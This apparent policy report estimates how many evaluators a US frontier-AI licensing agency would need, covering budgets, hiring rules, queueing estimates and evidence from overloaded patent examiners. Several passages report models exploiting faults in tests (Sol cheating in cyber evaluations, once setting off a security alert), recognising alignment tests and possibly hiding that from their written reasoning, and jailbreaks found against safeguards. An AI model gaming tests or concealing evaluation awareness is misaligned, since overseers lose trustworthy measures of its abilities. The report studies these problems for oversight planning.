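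Evaluators also save work by relying on earlier results. When METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from its finding that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks, then checked whether the new model was such an improvement. OpenAI reasoned similarly about its GPT-5.6 models. It tested the largest, Sol, for the most dangerous level of hacking ability and extended the negative result to Terra and Luna, which had scored lower on related tests. An agency that accepted this reasoning could issue three licences after little more than one full cyber evaluation.

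The search for jailbreaks is the most automated part of testing, and GPT-5.6 is a good case for judging whether automation can replace experts. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours on automated attacks. That much computing would take 1,000 chips about 29 days and cost about $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The best universal jailbreak the search found succeeded on 10% of tasks in a hacking benchmark at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened its defences.

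UK AISI's experts nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every round of their own testing, often within hours. They had help that real attackers would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policy and live feedback from its filters. Even so, they found attacks that the automated search had missed, so testing still needed experts.

The same case shows that finding a flaw can take much less time than dealing with it. OpenAI tried to fix each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, and the institute then attacked the improved system. By launch, OpenAI had worked on every reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. A licensing agency that required models to have no universal jailbreaks might never approve any model. It would instead need a rule for how much expert effort an attack must take before the safeguards count as good enough, and that rule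 would largely determine how long a review takes.

### Why stronger models take more work

Specialists have to build new tests as models improve, because a test that one model almost completely solves can't measure how much stronger the next one is. OpenAI's collection of hacking challenges became too easy, so the company put together a new set of 63 that GPT-5.3 Codex had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on it. UK AISI's hardest hacking puzzles are also becoming too easy, with Sol solving 95% of them. Sol also completed a simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5.

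Capable agents also need longer test runs. UK AISI found that raising the compute limit changes how capable a model appears. An evaluator with little compute may therefore finish on time but underestimate what the model can do.

Cheating by models adds work that is harder to automate. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a human, that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests so often that the estimate depended on how evaluators counted the cheating. METR (2026) obtained about 11 hours when it counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures reliable, and more runs of the same tests would not have solved the problem. It based its judgement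 instead on OpenAI's other results and the general trend.

UK AISI has found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of the institute's cyber samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%, so the rate does not simply rise with each model. Evaluators have to look for cheating each time, and one of Sol's attempts set off a security alert at the institute.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI, found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Evaluators need further experiments to find out which.

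This evidence suggests that small updates need less work, while models clearly stronger than their predecessors need more expert work. OpenAI described its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release, despite the automation. The growth in total work can't be determined without data on staff hours.

The number of evaluations per model may also rise. UK AISI suggested in 2024 that testing should ideally be repeated when a model in training passes the previous best and after major updates. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An agency that tested a model during training, before release and after one major update would carry out three reviews, whereas a release licence requires one.

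### Where evaluators lacked time or access

Evaluators have said publicly that they needed more time or better access. In 2024 UK AISI said that delivering rigorous results on tight schedules was a key challenge, especially before a release. It ran into this problem at the end of its GPT-5.5 testing. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the institute found the six-hour jailbreak, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. A short extension might have been enough for that check.

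METR has met limits that extra days would not remove. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, but METR (2025) warned that using this approach for more capable models would take considerable work. A year later, with GPT-5.6, METR wanted to know whether training was making models better behaved or merely better at avoiding detection. It concluded that ordinary pre-release testing cannot answer this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

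Jake Taylor, who helped establish the American institute in 2023, draws a similar lesson from its early years. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) writes that the team was small and excellent but lacked the money and access to work inside the laboratories. Taylor compares current evaluations to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, which shows that it failed but not at which step. Taylor wants Congress to fund evaluators who work alongside the developers. These evaluators could begin before a model was finished and might shorten the final review, but the government would have to pay them even when no model was waiting for a decision.

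## How many evaluators governments have and what limits hiring

CAISSI, the agency most likely to supply evaluators for an American frontier licence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director, has lost staff and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Press reports in spring 2026 put its staff at about 30, which is consistent with its budget at the time.

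### What the money buys

Employing a federal evaluator costs much more than the evaluator's salary. IFP, a Washington think tank, assumes pay of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and agency operating costs. That gives about $350,000 per employee. IFP then adds 10% for other overheads, and a further 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% for computing. On these assumptions, an agency needs about $454,000 a year per employee.

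Congress gave the centre $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In fiscal 2026 the centre also had about $5 million from a two-year federal technology loan. The House science committee has approved H.R. 9363, which would provide $20 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would provide $100 million a year for three years.

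| Budget | Per year | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
| Appropriation plus loan, fiscal 2026 | $15 million | 33 |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | $26 million | 57 |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | $84 million | 185 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 220 |

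The $15 million for 2026 would support about 33 people, close to the reported 30. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so unless other money has replaced the loan, the centre may now be able to afford only about 22. These figures are rough because IFP applies one salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior engineers.

Many of these people would not test models. IFP expects one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, so a staff of 30 would include three or four in support. Others would write standards, brief officials or deal with industry. In IFP's $84 million version, about 70 people would build tests and 39 would run them and follow developments in AI. In the same proportions, about 18 of a staff of 30 would build or run tests.

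IFP's estimate also covers a centre that does research and voluntary testing. A licensing agency would need lawyers and case managers as well, so $84 million would pay for fewer evaluators.

The AP's comparison implies a budget of about $80 million for UK AISI, which had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, had more than 125 employees that year, but they included lawyers, economists and policy staff. The office also promotes AI research and investment, and only one of its units specialises in the safety of the most capable models. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help testing for biological, cyber and other severe risks.

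Obernolte thinks the American centre will eventually need close to $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment to H.R. 9363 for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Cato, a libertarian think tank, judged that $100 million would comfortably cover the forecast costs. The June draft would end the centre's legal authority after three years unless Congress renewed it. That would make it harder to recruit people who want a permanent job.

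The Commerce Department could also expand the centre without a new law. According to IFP, NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and managers can move roughly 70% of it between programmes. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take just under a tenth of that flexible money. NIST would have to cut other research, so the centre's present size partly reflects the department's own priorities.

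### Pay

At a House hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that evaluators could easily earn more in the private sector. In 2025, Anthropic advertised many research engineer jobs with salaries above $300,000, not counting any shares. The federal maximum in IFP's estimate is $195,200.

A larger appropriation pays for more posts but does not raise that maximum. IFP suggests hiring senior researchers through special federal categories for scientists and other senior specialists. In 2025 these could pay up to about $225,000, which closes less than a third of the gap with a $300,000 salary. For the agency to match company salaries, Congress would have to exempt it from federal pay limits as well as give it more money.

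Britain's experience suggests that an agency can recruit well without matching industry pay. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. Just over half of the top figure was a special allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. At that year's exchange rates, £145,000 was roughly $190,000, about the same as the top of the American scale. AI companies pay less in London than in San Francisco, so the gap between UK AISI's pay and industry's is smaller. Even so, UK AISI hired several times as many technical people as CAISI at similar top salaries, which suggests that a shortage of funded posts limits CAISI's hiring at least as much as a shortage of applicants.

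Some experts will accept lower pay for a year or two of public service. Kratsios wants the centre to recruit people for such "tours of duty". Short terms make hiring easier, but the agency has to train replacements constantly.

### Hiring rules and freezes

A federal agency normally has to advertise a post, rate the applicants, give preference to veterans and choose from a shortlist. Under direct-hire authority, it still has to advertise the post but can skip the other steps and appoint any qualified applicant. The Commerce Department used this authority to staff CHIPS for America, its semiconductor subsidy programme.

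In its June 2026 proposal for a federal AI law, OpenAI asks for CHIPS-style direct hiring at CAISI and expects this to allow both fast recruitment and competitive pay. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that it would only speed up hiring. Direct hire changes how an agency selects people, but separate laws determine what it can pay them.

The time saved could still matter. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps run the testing scheme under the June executive order, has lost about a third of its staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*, Government Executive). Government Executive also reported that the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog that House Democrats asked to investigate the losses, took about 103 days on average to fill critical posts in fiscal 2024. If a new AI agency hired at that speed, a post would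 stay empty for more than three months each time an evaluator left without notice.

Direct hire does not help if the president has stopped hiring. President Trump froze most federal civilian recruitment in January 2025. That October he replaced the freeze with a system in which committees of senior officials approve most new appointments. Without such approval, an agency with money in its budget and qualified applicants may still be unable to fill a post.

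Managers can get around some of these rules by borrowing people. IFP mentions temporary assignments from universities and other agencies, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies may join the centre's tests, and they also advise it through a task force called TRAINS. IFP considers borrowed staff too piecemeal to sustain even its minimal centre. The lending agencies can also recall them, most likely during a security emergency, when everyone is busy.

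### Security clearances

Evaluators need security clearances to work at classified test sites and to see secret information about weapons or foreign hackers. In late 2024 the government took about eight months to process a typical Top Secret clearance. New employees can do unclassified work in the meantime, and some receive temporary clearances. But an agency that hired 20 people after a backlog appeared might wait most of a year before all of them could work on the most sensitive tests.

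Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. This excludes many AI researchers in American laboratories, whatever the agency offers to pay.

Agencies can buy classified computers and secure rooms, but money does less to speed up background investigations, which a Defense Department agency carries out for most of the government. The Institute for Security and Technology says CAISI also lacked established channels for intelligence and weapons experts to contribute classified data to its evaluations. Agencies could set up these channels before a licensing law took effect, at little cost compared with salaries.

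### Conflicts of interest

The people best qualified to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances. An engineer who still owns shares in OpenAI would have to sell them, obtain a waiver or stay away from OpenAI's applications. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, though officials who must sell can often defer the tax.

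A separate ethics rule generally bars new officials from working on matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless the agency makes an exception. If six of an agency's 18 testers had recently left the same developer, only 12 could review that developer's next model without an exception, and the six excluded might include the people who knew its systems best.

A bigger budget helps only by letting the agency hire enough people to work around such gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks movement of staff between the laboratories and the government is nearly unavoidable, and criticises OpenAI's proposal for omitting recusal rules and waiting periods for people who move between the two. Stricter rules would make the agency's decisions more credible but shrink the pool of recruits, especially if they prevented evaluators from returning to industry.

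### Turnover and political control

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI and dismissed him within days. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) quoted unnamed officials as saying that nobody had told them of the appointment. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people blamed the dismissal on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. These accounts do not establish why Burns was dismissed, but other people who work at AI laboratories may now wonder whether their employer would count against them in government hiring.

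Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to CyberScoop. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Three officials would be a tenth of a staff of 30.

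Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already written to the White House in June about reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test results (Budd, 2026). Researchers build their careers on published work, and UK AISI publishes a lot of it. A ban on publication therefore takes away something a government laboratory could offer instead of high pay.

The AP reported in November that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre will alter or soften its findings to suit the administration or the industry. Others expect the closer tie to bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, and even with more money the centre might struggle to recruit scientists who want independence.

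Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term and protect the centre's right to publish. Neither change would cost much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that even funding at the British level might not give CAISI the authority to do its job, because no law sets out its responsibilities.

### Private auditors, nonprofits and research centres

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The auditors are to "monitor model safety", according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies had already accepted independent audits in a September accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes that accord as self-regulation.

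Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract in December with an auditor that has not yet assembled a team. Four weeks is also too short to train new evaluators, so the six companies will have to use existing organisations. If those organisations expand, they may recruit from CAISSI.

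The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in June that no meaningful pool of qualified frontier auditors existed, and Anthropic (2026) agreed that the field was immature. Specialist groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular can pay more than the government and hire without federal procedures, but they are small and rely on developers for access.

Private companies can also contribute part of an evaluation. In October the data company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed in partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such work can save government chemists time, but neutral suppliers are hard to find. Meta, for example, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Meta's stake matters less for a test that outsiders can inspect than for a confidential judgement about whether one of Meta's models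 is safe.

Federally funded research centres would avoid some of these conflicts. The Federation of American Scientists wants them to act as assessors, and names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their government agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They can also pay salaries outside the federal scale. But Congress limits how many staff-years the Defense Department can buy from such centres each year, and AI reviews would compete with defence projects for the same people.

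### Government evaluators or a private market

The Institute for Security and Technology compares the idea of licensed AI assessors with FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud computing services. FedRAMP relies on private assessors because there are too many services for officials to examine. The institute argues that officials could evaluate frontier AI themselves because there are only about five developers. Developers would then not be paying their own examiners, and evaluators would have easier access to the classified information they need.

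Staffing needs depend more on the number of reviews than on the number of companies. Five developers that each submitted six models or major updates a year would generate 30 reviews. The institute accepts that the number of reviews could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, and it considers a mix of public and private assessment reasonable.

Cato makes the main political argument for private assessors. If the government does all the testing, it could use unfounded safety claims to block companies it dislikes, and outside assessors would make that harder. The dismissal of Burns and the dispute over Anthropic's models partly support this argument. Cato also worries that the industry could gain influence over a licensing scheme for assessors. Under the June draft, CAISI would write the rules for assessors and oversee them, so political pressure on CAISI could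 affect them too.

Anthropic proposes a compromise that would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators, and a government team might eventually supplement or replace them. Anthropic is a developer and has an interest in the outcome, but random assignment and pooled funding would both weaken a developer's influence over its evaluator.

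The government seems likely to build review capacity faster at first, since it could expand an existing centre instead of waiting for a market to form. That depends on the centre keeping its leaders and senior staff, which it failed to do in 2026. Private assessors would add to total capacity mainly by attracting people who cannot or will not work for the government, such as foreign researchers, or engineers unwilling to take a large pay cut. If they only hired evaluators away from CAISSI, the country would have no more people able to test frontier models than before.

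## How long a frontier licence might take at different staffing levels

An agency with about 50 evaluators could probably have reviewed each new flagship model of 2026 without a long queue, if each review had taken six people ten weeks. It would have needed about 160 to review every named version. Governments have not published such estimates. These are this report's own, based on a count of actual releases and assumed staff time.

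### How many applications 2026 would have produced

The count covers language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between January and early December. It relies mainly on OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and Google's developer notes (2026), with later dates from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It excludes Google's small open-weight Gemma models and models built only for images, video, speech, robotics or classification. It adds two Anthropic models missing from the company's list, Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2.

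| Developer | Every named version | New flagships | Above a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 5 | At least 2 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5 | At least 1 |
| Google | 12 | 3 | At least 3 |
| Total | 50 | 13 | At least 6 |

A flagship here is a general-purpose model that was its developer's most capable at launch, even if only selected customers could use it. The threshold is 53 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both had that score at the start of October, according to DemandSphere (2026). The figures in the last column are minimums because they include only models with a known score or ranking.

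The number of applications depends on how the law defines what needs a licence. Google DeepMind released four versions of Gemini 4 (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) within seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A law that counted every version would have required four applications, one that counted only new flagships would have required two (Argon and Carbon), and one that licensed whole model families would have required one. Argon went to vetted cyber defenders on 30 September and to paying customers on 13 October, so a law that counted every version and also required permission for each widening of access would have required a fifth application. Neon scored only one point more than Carbon, so an agency might let Google rely on Carbon's results when applying for Neon.

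Safeguards raise the same difficulty. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. When users ask Fable 5 about some sensitive topics, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The table counts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two versions but one flagship. Some changes have no version number. OpenAI updated the model behind its "chat-latest" labels seven times between February and October, and the table counts none of these updates.

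If a law covered every developer, the number would be far higher. LLM Gateway's *AI models released in 2026* (2026) lists 111 models from 18 providers by about mid-August, including some image and video models. At that rate, the total for the year would be around 180.

### Assumptions and results

The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- Developers file 8, 17 or 67 applications a year. These are the three totals plus a third, to allow for the rest of December and for other developers.
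- A review occupies six evaluators for 4, 10 or 26 weeks, which is 24, 60 or 156 person-weeks.
- Out of every ten evaluators, six are reviewing at any time. The other four are building tests, training or on leave. An agency with 30, 100 or 300 evaluators can therefore run 3, 10 or 30 review teams.
- All teams share one queue and take one application at a time. Applications arrive at random and review lengths vary, as in the simple queueing model.

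The four-week review matches the time METR had with GPT-5. The ten-week review allows eight weeks for all three of UK AISI's testing tiers and two for a written decision. The 26-week review is a guess at how long a deeper investigation of a model's training might take. The team size is also a guess, because testers rarely publish staff numbers.

Each cell of the table gives utilisation, then the mean time from application to decision.

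| Applications per year | Review length | 30 evaluators | 100 evaluators | 300 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 weeks | 21%, 4 weeks | 6%, 4 weeks | 2%, 4 weeks |
| 8 | 10 weeks | 51%, 12 weeks | 15%, 10 weeks | 5%, 10 weeks |
| 8 | 26 weeks | 133%, keeps growing | 40%, 26 weeks | 13%, 26 weeks |
| 17 | 4 weeks | 44%, 4 weeks | 13%, 4 weeks | 4%, 4 weeks |
| 17 | 10 weeks | 109%, keeps growing | 33%, 10 weeks | 11%, 10 weeks |
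| 17 | 26 weeks | 283%, keeps growing | 85%, 35 weeks | 28%, 26 weeks |
| 67 | 4 weeks | 172%, keeps growing | 52%, 4 weeks | 17%, 4 weeks |
| 67 | 10 weeks | 429%, keeps growing | 129%, keeps growing | 43%, 10 weeks |
| 67 | 26 weeks | 1,117%, keeps growing | 335%, keeps growing | 112%, keeps growing |

In most cells, the agency either has almost no queue or can't keep up with applications. Only two cells show a stable queue of more than a few days. When there are enough teams, the applicant waits about as long as the review takes, and hiring more evaluators shortens the wait only if they can divide the work on a single model.

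The number of applications affects the result most. The broadest definition creates more than eight times as much work as the narrowest, while the longest review takes six and a half times as much work as the shortest. The difference is small, and the staff figures are much less certain than the release count. If a review needed 12 people instead of six, every staffing requirement would double.

In practice, review capacity stops limiting the pace of approvals when the average application waits less than two weeks for a team. Keeping waits that short takes about 50 evaluators if the agency receives 17 applications a year and each review lasts ten weeks. It takes about 120 if each review lasts 26 weeks, about 160 if every version needs a ten-week review, and nearly 400 if every version needs a 26-week review. At IFP's figure of $454,000 per employee, 50 evaluators would cost about $23 million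 a year and 160 would cost about $73 million, excluding lawyers and case managers.

By this measure CAISSI is too small. Perhaps 18 of its reported 30 staff build or run tests, too few for two full review teams. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and could comfortably handle the flagship models unless reviews took half a year.

### What a release licence would delay

OpenAI launched five flagships between 5 March and 17 November, on average nine weeks apart. The last date comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). If each flagship had needed a ten-week review before release and the agency had enough teams, OpenAI could still have released one every nine weeks, but its customers would have been about one version behind what it had built.

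An index of AI capability gives a rough idea of what the public loses from a delay. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one score and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ten-week delay would leave the public 2.7 points behind, about three-fifths of the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. A 26-week delay would leave the public seven points behind.

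These losses would not accumulate as long as the agency kept up with applications. But if it had only 30 evaluators and received 17 applications a year, each taking ten weeks to review, the wait would grow by about five weeks every year.

Some models would hardly be worth submitting. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and replaced it eight weeks later, so a ten-week review would have outlasted it. GPT-5.6 Sol was due to spend 24 weeks in ChatGPT, from 9 July to 23 December. A developer facing a 26-week review would probably have skipped that model and applied for a later one.

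A ten-week delay would slow development only modestly if the developer already sold an earlier model, because the developer could keep training models and using them internally.

### Permission for internal use or training

Requiring a licence for internal use could slow development much more. If a developer could not start on its next flagship model until its staff were allowed to use the last one, a ten-week review would lengthen a nine-week cycle to 19 weeks and cut the number of generations produced each year by more than half.

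That is an extreme case, because staff could keep using the previous model while they waited. If research goes a fifth faster with the newest model than with its predecessor, work that takes nine weeks with the new model would take just under eleven with the old one, and the developer's pace would fall by about a sixth. The effect of an internal-use licence therefore depends on how much each model contributes to building the next, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

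The number of applications for a training licence would depend on the computing threshold. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. The first was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, so the projection averages around 15 models a year, close to the estimate's 17 flagships.

A ten-week review need not delay a training run by ten weeks. Developers know months ahead that a large run will need data and computing power, and they could apply for a licence while they prepare. But the delay would be hard to avoid for a run that depends on the results of the previous one. A researcher who discovered a better training method in May could not try it at full scale until July or August, unless the existing licence allowed changes of method.

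### Open-weight competitors

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a licensing agency has little control over one published abroad. Suppose the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones available to the public.

A ten-week delay would use up most of that lead, and American customers would get a licensed model about three weeks before an open model of similar ability appeared. With a 26-week review, the open model would arrive three months before the licensed one. The public would then have access to the capability while an American company was still waiting to sell its product. The licence might still be worthwhile if the licensed model had better safeguards, though customers who wanted to misuse a model would choose the one without them.

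This comparison assumes that open-weight developers would continue at their present pace. If they learn partly by copying released closed models, delaying those releases would also slow the open-weight developers, and the three-month gap might persist. A licence for training or internal use could narrow the gap further, because it would slow American development itself.

### Why the estimate could be far wrong

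The number of applications will probably rise above its 2026 level. The three companies released 20 of their 50 versions in the first half of the year and the other 30 in the next five months. More developers are also reaching the frontier. *July 2026 AI Releases* (Sankrityayan, 2026) reports that two well-funded newcomers released their first models in July, and Evertune (2026) dates Meta's first frontier-level models to 12 October. The extra third that the estimate allows for other developers may therefore be too small.

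Fixed thresholds cover more models every year. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model with critical cybersecurity capability. A law based on that level would therefore have required nothing from OpenAI before September. But at least six models reached the 53-point threshold in the autumn. If that rate continued, the narrowest definition in the table would produce nearly 30 applications a year instead of eight.

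If licences are required above a fixed computing threshold, the number of models that need review will grow. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above one such threshold will rise from 30 at the start of 2027 to over 200 at the start of 2030, or about 57 new models a year. An agency with 100 evaluators can complete 52 ten-week reviews a year. For the lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which the EU's AI Act uses, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Lawmakers could keep the workload down by raising the threshold regularly, but this would exempt models that would have counted as dangerous a year earlier.

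Releases also come in clusters, which the simple queueing model leaves out. At least 11 of the 50 versions came out in September and only one in January. On 22 September alone, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An agency that could handle the yearly total might still have a queue every autumn.

Licensing would change how developers release models, probably in the agency's favour. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol. If each review took ten weeks, it would have had little reason to file for both and might have combined them, so 67 applications is probably too high for a law that counted every version. Staged release could work against the agency. GPT-6 Astra went first to members of OpenAI's Daybreak security programme and was due to reach paying subscribers within days, 9to5Mac reported. Developers might extend such programmes to thousands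 of customers if the law did not treat them as a release.

The greatest uncertainty is how far AI will speed up development and evaluation. Utilisation depends on the ratio of development speed to evaluation speed. If developers produced models twice as fast and evaluators also worked twice as fast, the agency would need no more staff, and the public would still be about one version behind. If only development doubled in speed, the agency would need twice as many teams, the public would fall two versions behind, and each week of delay would hold back twice as much progress.

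Evaluation probably can't speed up as much as development, because some of the work depends on people. Suppose AI made six weeks of a ten-week review ten times faster, but expert judgement, the developer's replies and the written decision still took the other four weeks. The review would take 4.6 weeks. If development also became ten times faster, each developer would finish a new flagship about every six days, and five successors would be ready before the agency decided on the first. The agency would receive 170 applications a year and need at least 150 evaluators to keep up, three times as many as in the original case.

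Evaluators may also have weaker tools than the people whose work they check. A developer's staff can use their newest model as soon as it works, while an agency may have only models already on sale. A licensing law could narrow this gap by letting evaluators use the model under review to help test it, although they would then have to check that the model was not hiding its own faults.

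## Whether overloaded patent examiners and judges lower their standards

Overloaded reviewers may shorten their reviews instead of letting a queue build up. When American patent examiners and federal appeals judges had less time per case, the examiners granted more patents and the judges overturned fewer lower-court rulings. Both findings come from natural experiments, in which workloads changed for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases.

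### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A US patent examiner decides whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious to a specialist. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and must grant the patent unless they can explain why the law rules it out. The review takes 19 hours on average.

The Patent and Trademark Office allots hours to each application based on the field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10 to 15%. For inventions in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. The office enforces these limits through quotas of finished work, which it checks every two weeks.

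Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), measured what happens when promotion leaves examiners less time to review applications. They used records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012, along with staff lists showing the grades of about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, rather than comparing senior examiners with junior ones, because the people who win promotion may have been more lenient all along.

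Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a small group of specialists, so a promoted examiner should not start receiving better inventions. The two researchers checked this using features of applications that examiners cannot influence. When examiners were promoted, the share of their applications already filed in Europe and Japan did not change meaningfully, and the share from large companies changed very little.

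The table shows how decisions changed between GS-7 and GS-14, as the allotted time fell by about half.

| Measure | Average | Change | Change after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | Up 18.6 points | Up 10.3 points |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45% | Down 5.0 points | Down 4.6 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 55% | Down 5.1 points | Down 2.0 points |
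| US patents that Europe and Japan also granted | 44% | – | Down 7.0 points |

Halving the time therefore changed the outcome for 10% to 20% of applications. Rejections for obviousness fell most, and they take the longest to prepare because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier sources. The European and Japanese offices apply similar rules but spend more on each application, so their decisions are a rough check on American ones. Their lower approval rate suggests the extra American patents were weaker than average, though not that all were invalid.

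Grant rates jumped at each promotion and then drifted down while the examiner stayed in the same grade, so experience alone does not explain the pattern. From examiners' ninth year at GS-14, their grant rates were over five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Higher pay does not explain the pattern either, because examiners also receive raises within a grade, without losing review time, and their grant rates did not keep climbing.

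Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the last two promotions also allow examiners to sign off some or all of their own decisions. Grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which left the formal supervision rules unchanged, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks. This would explain the observed pattern only if they relaxed their checks suddenly at each promotion and then gradually tightened them again, which seems less likely than a shortage of time.

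In theory, hurried reviewers could make more mistakes in both directions, as in the model by Alizamir and colleagues. Patent examiners' extra mistakes seem to be mostly wrongful grants. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applicants were no more likely to appeal against rejections by time-pressed examiners. The law helps explain this, because an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse a patent has to grant it.

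In *Patent Quality in the United States*, Harutyunyan, Chervenak and colleagues (2024) conclude that the office rejects good applications more often than it grants bad ones, contrary to the common belief that it is too lenient overall. This is consistent with the promotion results, which concern the effect of losing time rather than the total number of errors, but it means that some of the extra grants could have been correct. The European and Japanese decisions suggest that many were not, though they cover only inventions valuable enough for someone to seek protection in all three places.

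### Backlogs and repeat applications

The patent office has been slow as well as lenient. In fiscal 2012 it had a backlog of over 600,000 applications, and the average application took more than 32 months. The time examiners were given per application had hardly changed since 1976, apart from a two-hour increase in 2010. As the backlog grew, the office let applicants wait instead of officially shortening reviews.

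A backlog can make an agency more lenient. An applicant refused by the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office can restart the examination by filing a repeat application, as many times as they like. Repeat filings grew from 11% of applications in fiscal 1980 to 40% in fiscal 2012. In *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015), Frakes and Wasserman argue that an overloaded office can reduce its future work by granting more patents, since an applicant who receives a patent has less reason to file again.

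The patent office also earns money when it grants a patent. In fiscal 2011 it spent about $3,600 examining an average application but charged a large company only $1,090. Fees for issuing and renewing patents made up the difference and provided over half of its patent income.

To test whether these incentives affect decisions, Frakes and Wasserman collected data on all 4.7 million applications filed between 1991 and 2010. For each year, they estimated how easily fees from existing patents could cover the cost of examining pending applications. They then compared 37 fields of technology. If the office grants patents to prevent repeat filings, a shortage of money should raise grant rates most in fields where applicants often refile.

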